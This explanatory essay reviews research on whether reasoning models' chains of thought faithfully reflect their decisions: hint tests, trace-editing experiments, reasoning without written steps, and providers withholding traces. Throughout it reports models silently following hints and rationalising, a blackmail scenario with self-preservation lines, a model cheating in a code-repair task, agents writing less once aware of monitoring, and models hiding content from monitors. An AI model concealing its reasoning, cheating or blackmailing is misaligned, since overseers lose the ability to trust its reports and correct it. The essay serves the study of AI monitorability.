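For the expert's opinion, the patterns and panel accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. Nearly every trace mentioned the expert, so the dispute was about whether the mention amounted to an admission. The two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5 per cent of these cases, but their overall rates alone would produce agreement in about 53.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, expresses this as

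$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06,$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the patterns and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third.

Judges can also disagree when they apply the same standard. In the forum replication, Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1's traces far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, while Claude 3 Opus, an older model given the same traces and instructions, came close to Anthropic's figure. Without reliable labels, nobody can say which judge was right. Zaman and Srivastava did compare their judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, with their own reading of the traces, and the two agreed 80 per cent of the time. An error rate of that size could easily obscure the differences between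 models that many of these studies report.

The wording of the hints also matters. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, for instance describing the professor as an expert in the subject, and Young suggests this as one reason R1 scored higher. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged leaked answers only 1 to 3 per cent of the time but acknowledged a user's opinion 17 to 47 per cent of the time. Young's judge found nearly the opposite order, rating models most open about illicit information and much less open about an expert's opinion. When METR changed small details in how Claude 3.7 Sonnet received its hints, the scores for different kinds of hint changed too. Researchers therefore need to test several wordings of each type of influence before claiming that models conceal one more than another.

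Studies also differ in which trials they count. Mehta's 20.7 per cent covers every trial, including the many in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. If a hint had no effect on the answer, leaving it out of the trace does not hide a cause. Across the three conditions of the main experiment, Mehta counted 382 trials in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. All of them must have come from the 3,819 trials without the reporting instruction, since every response under that instruction counted as a mention. Models therefore used the hint silently in about 10 per cent of those trials, compared with the nearly 80 per cent in which they did not mention it.

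Differences in hint correctness may explain part of the remaining gap between Anthropic's and Young's results. Anthropic used both correct and incorrect hints, whereas Young used only incorrect ones, which models acknowledge more readily.

Keeping only the traces that end in a correct answer can distort a comparison even more, as *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows with a calculation. On very hard tasks, a model that reasons faithfully may almost never succeed unless a shortcut also points to the answer. If faithful reasoning alone succeeds 1 time in 1,000 and the paper's other settings are kept, a model that reasons faithfully 70 per cent of the time but has a shortcut on only 1 per cent of questions would be faithful in 31 per cent of its correct traces. A model that reasons faithfully half the time and has a shortcut on half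 the questions would be faithful in 54 per cent. The less faithful model looks better because shortcuts lead more of its faithful traces to correct answers. Such reversals become much rarer when faithful reasoning alone succeeds 1 time in 20.

The score can even fall when a model becomes less open to influence. Luo and colleagues told two small models to ignore any opinion the user expressed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the hint score dropped from 22.5 to 1.9 per cent. The same model improved from 0.27 to 0.48 on another measure, the correlation between how strongly each part of the prompt affects the answer and how often the explanation cites it as an influence. The hint score is calculated only from answers that the hint still changes, whereas the correlation can also improve when a hint loses its influence.

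Some newer experiments avoid several of these problems. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model first answers correctly, so the model is unlikely to have switched to the hinted answer without the hint. It also uses open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, which makes the hinted answer hard to reach by guessing. However, it still relies on a single judge to assess each trace.

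### Rationalisation without a planted hint

All these experiments put something artificial into the prompt, and models might treat an obvious hint differently from an ordinary influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without hints. They asked whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, then checked whether the models gave the same answer both times.

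One pair of questions compared the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, and one trace correctly placed the two in different hemispheres. It also wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river. One of these traces argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated geography inclined the model to answer no.

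The team built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question from 15 models, plus one model without instruction training. They called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

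GPT-4o-mini met the conditions on 13.5 per cent of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4 per cent. Reasoning models did much better. R1 met them on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04 per cent (two pairs). More reasoning did not always help, because with a much larger budget Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes invented grounds for answering questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

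Unstable recall could produce the same pattern. If the order of the names changes which facts a model retrieves, its reasoning may be faithful but start from different facts each time. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which way the causation runs, but they give two reasons to favour rationalisation. Models often kept their facts fixed for one version of a question and changed them for the other in ways that supported the biased answer. Measurements inside the network also partly predicted the bias before the model had written any reasoning.

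Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04 per cent is compatible with its 25 per cent on Anthropic's test because the two figures are shares of different things. Anthropic's test includes only answers that the hint changed, and measures how many of their traces mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues count all question pairs, including the great majority in which no bias was strong enough to produce a contradiction. Their result shows that unprompted rationalisation occurs and that this form of it is rare in reasoning models. It doesn't estimate how often those models disclose a bias when they have one, and it misses any bias that doesn't lead to opposite mistakes on paired questions.

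### When following the hint takes work

Almost every hint described so far gives the model the answer. METR tested this by asking models to state immediately which answer a hint pointed to, and the models could do so nearly every time for three of Anthropic's original hints. This supports the earlier objection that models can follow such hints without writing out any reasoning, a limitation Anthropic also acknowledges.

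To test hints that do need written steps, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a software update gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were maths problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR found 21,272 traces where the model needed written steps to use the clue, and only three of them plausibly left out both those steps and any mention of the clue.

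That standard is looser than the one in the hint test. A trace passes if it shows the calculation, even if it gives a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. When METR required traces to acknowledge that the model was using a clue, they were not reliably faithful even for complex clues. The looser standard may still be enough for monitoring. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question and the trace but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the traces that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, since METR used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and the honest traces came from different prompts and easier problems.

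Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, ran a related test on 11 models in 2026 without pushing them to use the hints. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance, often without saying so. The rate of silent following exceeded chance by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, the lowest of the group, and by 38 for GPT-5.5, the highest. When the hint required a calculation, models mostly ignored it, and those that used it wrote the calculation out. Dhoot points out that this result cannot show whether the models were unable to work out the complex hints silently or were not inclined to follow them.

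A further experiment casts doubt on how much the need for written reasoning affects whether models mention hints. Dhoot measured how much each model needed written steps to solve five families of puzzle-like hints, then checked how often it failed to mention a hint it had followed. The two were barely related, and the omission rate never exceeded 30 per cent. Models mentioned most of these hints even when they could have solved them without writing out the steps, so their openness reflects a tendency to write things down rather than a need to.

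In METR's and Dhoot's harder tests, the difficult part was using the hint. These tests do not cover influences that need no written steps, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid experiment, which the traces almost never mentioned. METR expects similar omissions when a model takes a protected characteristic into account while reviewing a job application. The manager's note in the loan case is the same kind of influence.

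## Experiments that alter the trace, and reasoning that is never written

Hint tests change the question and check whether the trace mentions the change, but researchers can also edit the trace itself and see whether the answer changes. If the loan model still recommends approval after a researcher deletes the second half of its reasoning, that half probably didn't affect the answer. If the model switches to refusal when the researcher changes 35 per cent to 45 in the trace, it was using that figure.

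These experiments don't need a judge to decide what counts as a mention, so they avoid much of the problem that led to rates of both 32 and 95 per cent for DeepSeek R1. But they show only whether the text affects the answer, which is necessity in Jia and colleagues' sense, and a trace can affect the answer even if it leaves out the manager's note.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Most of the standard alterations go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut traces short, inserted errors, paraphrased the text and replaced it with dots. Other researchers swap in a trace that the model wrote for a different version of the problem. Each result has a usual interpretation:

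| Change to the trace | If the answer or accuracy holds | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The model had settled on its answer by then, or never needed the rest | The later steps contributed |
| Insert an error | The model ignored the step or repaired it | The model follows what is written |
| Paraphrase it | The meaning carries the information | The exact wording carries something a reader would miss |
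| Replace it with dots | The model can do without the words | The content matters |
| Swap in another trace | The answer comes from the prompt | The answer comes from the trace |

Lanham and colleagues used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests, and sampled 100 traces for each question. The traces were short by current standards, at four sentences on average. In the first experiment, the team cut each trace after every sentence in turn and made the model answer at once. Let $m(s)$ be the share of answers that match the original answer when the model sees only the first fraction $s$ of its trace. The area over that curve,

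$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m(s)\bigr)\,ds,$$

is zero if cutting never changes an answer, and grows as the answers come to depend on later sentences. The team calculated the same area for inserted errors.

| Test | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AOC, cutting | AOC, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
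| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on ARC Easy and more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA. How much the model relied on the trace had little to do with how much the trace helped. Reliance was second highest on LogiQA, although traces there raised accuracy by only a point, and on HellaSwag the model followed traces that lowered its accuracy.

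For the error test, a second model wrote a wrong version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. One algebra question involved 24 per cent of 30 per cent of a population. When the inserted sentence changed 24 to 20, the model worked out 6 per cent, found no such option and chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2. When the answer stays the same despite an error, the reason is harder to establish, because the model may have ignored the faulty sentence or read it closely enough to correct it. The second explanation is more likely now than it was in 2023, because reasoning models often go back over their own steps.

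The other two alterations tested for less obvious kinds of unfaithfulness. Replacing the trace with dots gave no gain in accuracy, however many dots were used, so the benefit of the trace did not come from extra computing time alone. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' experiment with dots and has the same limitation, since neither model had learned to use them. Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

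Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces than smaller ones on most of the tasks, and that models relied on them less for easier addition problems. They describe this as a decline in faithfulness, but it could equally be that the models needed the traces less. If a capable model can answer a science question without written reasoning, its answer can stay the same when the trace is cut short, and that doesn't show that the missing sentences were misleading.

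### How much the last line carries

When an answer does follow the trace, it may follow only the conclusion. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, gave models questions whose answers lie in supplied passages, then removed parts of the traces before the models answered. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the final line gave accuracy within 2 points of that with the full trace. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

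This fits the earlier point that any trace ending in its conclusion will pass a test of sufficiency. The model may still have needed the earlier steps to reach the final line, which came from a complete trace. The experiment concerns only the last stage, from trace to answer, where the model mostly copies from the trace, including its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, between 40 and 64 per cent of previously correct answers became wrong across four Qwen3 models, although the passages with the right answer were still in the prompt.

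Li and colleagues' main experiment put the trace in conflict with the evidence. They took a passage, such as one giving the comedian Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and made a second version with a different place. The model wrote a trace from one version and then had to answer when given the other. In one arrangement, which they call continuation, the old trace was in the model's own reasoning block and the answer came straight after it. In the other, a new request supplied the trace as ordinary text, followed by the evidence, with reasoning switched off.

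Under continuation, every model tested repeated the outdated conclusion in most conflicts (65.6 to 87.0 per cent). On one set of questions, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence 24 per cent of the time under continuation and 78 per cent in a separate request. Yet where trace and evidence agreed, deleting the trace lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements. A deletion test would have shown the same reliance on the trace in both and missed the difference in how the model settled conflicts.

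In two of the three models that answered both ways, most of the difference came from which text the model read last. Researchers who swap traces to find out where an answer comes from therefore need to report where in the input they placed the swapped trace. Continuation is closer to ordinary use, since a reasoning model normally answers directly after its own trace. In that arrangement, the answer usually matched the written conclusion.

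### Text the model would not have written

All these alterations share the weakness that the model may be reacting to text it would never have produced at that point, and its reaction may reveal little about how it uses its own text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call such edits off-policy. They resample instead, returning the model to a chosen point in its trace, letting it write many continuations, and keeping those that happen to express the idea under test.

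The researchers compared the two methods in a scenario in which a model could blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair, and in another about whistleblowing. They edited the reasoning by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in other contexts all had average effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The gap was narrower in the text right around the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 11 per cent of resampled sentences had no visible effect there, compared with 25 to 28 per cent of the others.

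A transformer computes its next token from the tokens before it, so a sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it. The resampled sentences must have worked better because of their content and how well they fitted the surrounding argument. Macar and colleagues observed that the models often ignored insertions that fitted poorly, or quickly overrode them. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that a model disregards its reasoning. However, resampling can't supply a sentence that the model almost never writes.

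Deletion needs similar care because a model may simply make the deleted point again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the rounds this took. They then measured the idea's importance as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{idea absent throughout}) \;\|\; p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{sentence present})\,\bigr].$$

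This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered most. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations, disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003.

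Writing the declaration down made almost no difference to the outcome, though a monitor reading those traces would naturally have taken it as the motive. Self-preservation may still have played a part, although Macar and colleagues are inclined to read the result as showing that it didn't. The threat was still in the prompt, and the thyroid experiment showed that something in the prompt can shape a whole trace without appearing in it as a reason.

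The same team used resampling to track how the influence of an unmentioned hint builds up over a trace. They took traces that a small version of R1 had written after being given a professor's wrong hint, without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model the first sentence of each trace, then the first two sentences, and so on. The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually as more of the trace was included, with no single sentence responsible. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait", which usually comes before the model rechecks its reasoning, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had a hint.

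They also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, keeping the CV the same but changing the name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Such traces almost never give the name as a reason. But the name affected which considerations the model mentioned, and some of these, such as the applicant being overqualified, pushed it strongly towards rejection.

### Whether models notice the edits

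A model might also detect that someone has tampered with its reasoning and change its behaviour as a result. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models detect such changes.

Their four models, each from a different developer, were gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3. The team altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

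Without a warning that their reasoning might have changed, the models detected changes no better than by guessing. With a warning they did modestly better, though often not statistically significantly so, even when the researchers had removed the entire second half of a trace. They spotted changes to another model's trace about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that they were reacting to oddities in the text rather than recognising their own style. When told that one step had changed and asked which, they found an irrelevant inserted sentence 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of the time on MMLU, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time.

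This removes one worry about the older experiments, at least for open models, but the larger one remains, because a model can pass over an ill-fitting sentence without reporting anything unusual. Napa and colleagues also cite informal experiments by Cywiński and colleagues in which models noticed edits more often when the edits affected a decision, and those edits matter most in a test of faithfulness. The strongest commercial models remain untested because their interfaces don't let outsiders insert a trace. Showing customers the full reasoning would not change that, since these experiments require writing to the trace as well as reading it.

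### Measuring reliance without editing the text

Researchers with access to a model's weights can leave the words alone. Jia and colleagues tried two such methods. The first blocks the connections through which the answer draws on the trace, and measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\bigr).$$

The second uses gradients. For each token $t$ in the input, let $g_t$ be the size of the change in the answer's loss, a measure of how improbable the answer is, for a tiny change in the vector that represents the token. Adding these sizes up separately over the prompt, the trace and the answer gives three totals, $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$. The trace's share of the whole is

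$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

A high share means the answer is more sensitive to the trace than to the prompt. Sufficiency is measured by how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the trace.

To check these measures, the team compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models found an acknowledgement of the hint in 89.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces and in 54.3 per cent of those from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The gradient and sufficiency measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the blocking measure wrongly ranked it as less faithful, by a statistically significant margin. Blocking may have a version of the problem with foreign text, because neither model had learned to answer with its trace cut off.

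The success of the gradient measure is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would be right half the time. A longer trace also adds more terms to the numerator, so the share can rise with length alone. The measure captures the effect of tiny changes, whereas deleting a sentence is a large change.

Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic, with a professor's guess in the prompt that was right three times in four. They got a more direct result by changing the guess in either the prompt or the trace at intervals during training and comparing the effects on the answer. As ordinary reinforcement learning went on, changing the guess in the prompt affected the answer more and more, though the traces seldom mentioned the guess. When the team let only the trace's tokens directly shape the updates to the network,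 changing the guess in the trace continued to affect the answer about as much as changing it in the prompt, or more. In a code-repair task, the same training method led a model to write its plan to cheat in the trace, but it kept cheating.

### Tracing the computation itself

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also produced the example of adding 36 and 59, examined the model's internal computation. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network that reproduces much of the model's activity using "features", each of which tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a number close to 36. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature increased or decreased the activity of others in producing the next token. They drew the strongest links as a graph, then suppressed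 features in the original model to check whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

In one case, researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine in a few passes. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards to 0.8 from the 4 in the prompt and the coming multiplication by 5. When the question instead involved the square root of 0.64, which is also 0.8, the graph showed the model calculating the root, although the two written derivations look equally sound.

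The cosine example also shows a gap in the editing experiments. If a researcher had changed 0.8 to 0.6 in the trace, the model would probably have answered 3, and the trace would have counted as necessary. The answer did follow from the trace, but the trace was still a rationalisation because the answer had determined the step. Editing a trace tests how the text affects the answer, whereas the unfaithfulness here was in how the model got from the prompt to the text.

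Such tracing is laborious, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network also misses part of the original's activity. The study therefore shows that backward reasoning of this kind occurs but does not establish how often. It also examined short derivations, from a model that did not produce the long traces of later reasoning models.

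### Problems solved with no written steps

The methods described so far require a written trace, so they cannot be used when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning. The range of problems that models can solve this way has grown quickly.

The usual measure is a time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, reaching 15 minutes would take more than two years, and reaching 40 minutes would take nearly four.

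The UK AI Security Institute reported much higher figures in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which summarises the Institute's pre-release tests of models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the measurements. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed at most about six minutes' worth.

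*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a less certain estimate of between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its tasks went beyond mathematics, but Astra solved too many of them for the suite to measure the upper end well. Astra came out in September 2026, but earlier work with the same suite, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that horizons might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

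These minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, and a network might shorten the work by recalling a similar problem. Recall can't fully explain Astra's improvement, though, because Astra also improved sharply on puzzles in which each step depends on the one before, such as following a chain of look-ups. The argument from necessity therefore begins to apply to Astra only on mathematics problems that take a person several times longer than those its predecessors needed written reasoning to solve.

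The Institute also tested how well models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网, recent models managed this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over traces of tens of thousands of words. The test measured ability under explicit instruction, and the Institute gave no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored, even though they had not been told to write less. In Mehta's experiment, however, a similar warning made no significant difference to how often models mentioned hints.

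A model told to leave a topic out of its reasoning has to avoid it in every sentence, so a long trace gives it many chances to mention the topic by mistake. A bias like the one in the thyroid experiment can go unmentioned without that effort, so a long trace is less likely to reveal it.

### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had built it with a technique called recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the technique and the reaction to it. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends it through some of the layers several times before it produces the next token. If the network has $L$ layers and runs a block of $k$ of them $r$ times, the number of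 consecutive layers behind each token is

$$L + (r-1)k.$$

A 60-layer network that runs 20 of its layers three times has an effective depth of 100 without any additional parameters. The technique is commercially attractive because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do more.

Looping serves the same purpose as writing an intermediate step and reading it back, but it produces no text. Written reasoning is passed on one token at a time, in a form people can usually interpret, whereas a loop passes a long list of numbers to the next round. Researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese", and many have long feared that competition would push companies towards it.

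The report caused alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some objected more to the precedent than to the size of the step. They thought no developer should give up any monitorability for performance, because others would follow.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes *The Information*'s reporting. OpenAI also told the outlet that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. It remains unconfirmed whether the model loops its layers.

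Pachocki's figure does rule out the most extreme version of the fear. If a task needs $N$ consecutive operations and each token allows $d$ of them, the model has to write roughly $N/d$ tokens. Doubling $d$ halves that number, which still leaves a lot of text for a long task. But the figure limits only the number of consecutive operations in a pass, and a better-trained network may achieve more with the same number. In the Institute's mathematics tests, Astra's horizon without written steps is more than six times that of any earlier model, a larger jump than a doubling of depth would suggest. OpenAI's researchers found a link between better initial training and unwritten reasoning, which could explain the jump without loops.

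OpenAI's own measurements are consistent with the Institute's. Its system card for Astra, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can follow the model through its chain of thought.

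## What providers withhold, why, and whether withholding works

OpenAI's staff can read Astra's chain of thought, so they could measure how much harder it had become to follow. Customers can't check that finding because OpenAI doesn't show them the text. Anthropic and Google also withhold the raw traces of their main models.

### What each provider shows

Practice differs between models from the same company, and Anthropic's has tightened since early 2025:

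| Provider and model | Date | What the customer receives | Who can read the raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | A summary in ChatGPT, nothing through the developer interface | OpenAI |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | Raw trace | Whoever runs the model |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | Late 2026 | The answer, plus a summary on request | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Raw trace, apart from flagged passages | Customers |
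| Anthropic Claude 4 to 4.6 | 2025–2026 | Summary and encrypted block | Anthropic, and a few customers by arrangement |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2 | 2026 | Encrypted block, plus a summary on request | Anthropic; no display setting returns it |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | The answer and an encrypted block, plus a summary on request | Google |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Raw trace | Anyone |
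| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | 2025 | Raw trace | Whoever runs the model |

In an earlier guide, *Building with extended thinking*, Anthropic told Claude 4 customers to contact its sales team in the rare cases where they needed the full text of the model's reasoning.

A customer who asks for a summary doesn't always get one. OpenAI may first require the customer's organisation to verify its identity. According to a reply in a thread on the company's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 sometimes leaves the summary out, particularly when the request lets the model use tools such as web search. Google's *Gemini thinking* says a summary may be empty if the model reasoned only briefly or reasoned in images. A model may therefore have reasoned even when the summary is empty, and the token count is a better guide to whether it did. In one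 of Google's sample responses, the model used 297 tokens for its reasoning and 171 for the answer, so nearly two-thirds of the output tokens the customer would pay for were hidden.

When a provider does return a summary, it is easy to mistake for the trace. OpenAI's published example, for a question about the capital of France, is written in the first person and includes remarks about wanting to keep the answer brief. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, 2026) used a rough automatic check to estimate that 97 per cent of summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini were in the first person. The typical summary was about a quarter as long as the reasoning it summarised.

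Some developers discover the difference only when they look for the original reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves each session to the user's disk. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening those logs to read the model's reasoning and finding only 600 encrypted characters.

### How hidden reasoning travels through a conversation

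Suppose the loan officer's software requests summaries of an Anthropic model's reasoning, and the officer then asks whether the overtime was essential. The software sends the question with the whole conversation, including the encrypted block. Anthropic's server checks that the block came from Claude and restores the original trace, so the model answers using the trace while the officer sees only the summary. If the trace mentions the manager's note and the summary leaves it out, the model's answer may draw on reasoning about the note that the officer cannot see.

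OpenAI and Google also offer to store the reasoning on their own servers, so the customer's software sends only a reference to the previous response. Customers whose agreements bar OpenAI from retaining any of their data have to use encrypted blocks instead. By default, GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models keep the reasoning from earlier turns, while older models dropped it.

Providers don't always carry reasoning over to the next turn. OpenAI removes it if the customer switches to a less capable model or a different model family, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes reasoning if someone has edited an earlier part of the conversation or if the end user's identifier has changed. Anthropic lets only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 read each other's reasoning blocks, and drops the blocks without an error message when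 the customer switches to any other model.

If the bank's software switches to a cheaper model partway through the conversation, the new model receives the earlier questions and answers but not the reasoning behind them. When the officer later asks why the overtime counted, the model can only construct a plausible reason from the visible text, and its reply may not show that the original reasoning is missing. Asking for the original reasoning won't reliably recover it either, because several recent Claude models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in an answer.

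### OpenAI's 2024 decision and its critics

OpenAI explained why it hid o1's raw chain of thought when it launched the model in September 2024. It wanted an untrained chain of thought that it could monitor, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It also didn't want users to see what it called "an unaligned chain of thought". OpenAI listed user experience and competitive advantage as factors too, but didn't say how much each factor counted.

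The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI would avoid polishing the trace for readers, but not why it withholds the unpolished trace from customers who are happy to read it. That part of the decision depends on the other factors.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This could help a student who wants to see the key step in a proof, but it does not specifically train the loan model to mention the manager's note.

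In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the same day, the software developer Willison (2024) objected to paying for tokens that customers couldn't see, and called the loss of transparency "a big step backwards" for people who build on these models. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on its models' reasoning. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues more broadly that traces, if faithful, could serve as a record that users and outside auditors inspect for errors and misconduct. The hint tests show that such a record would often be incomplete, but withholding it prevents people outside the company from inspecting even the part it does contain.

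OpenAI has since given different reasons in different places. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, its guide covering o3 and o4-mini, says users see only summaries "for safety" and doesn't mention competition at that point.

Five months after o1, Anthropic made the opposite choice and showed the raw reasoning trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which introduced the model, explained that the trace would help users understand and check answers, and that Anthropic's researchers had found contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers useful for detecting deception. Anthropic called the display a research preview and promised to reconsider it for later models, and Claude 4 came with summaries of its reasoning.

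### Copying by competitors

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A trace is especially useful for this because it shows the student model each step as well as the result.

In February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported attempts to extract their models' outputs or reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.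 According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

These are the companies' own accounts, and each company has a commercial interest in the matter. Even if they are accurate, hiding the trace deals with only part of the problem. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, and it targeted agentic coding and tool use. A competitor can learn a good deal about both from the code and the actions, which customers must be able to see.

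Competitors can also get some of the benefit of a reasoning trace without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's visible answers and summaries. It scored 76.0 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 68.4 per cent when trained on the answers alone. They conclude that hiding traces makes models less transparent to users but doesn't prevent others from copying the models' abilities.

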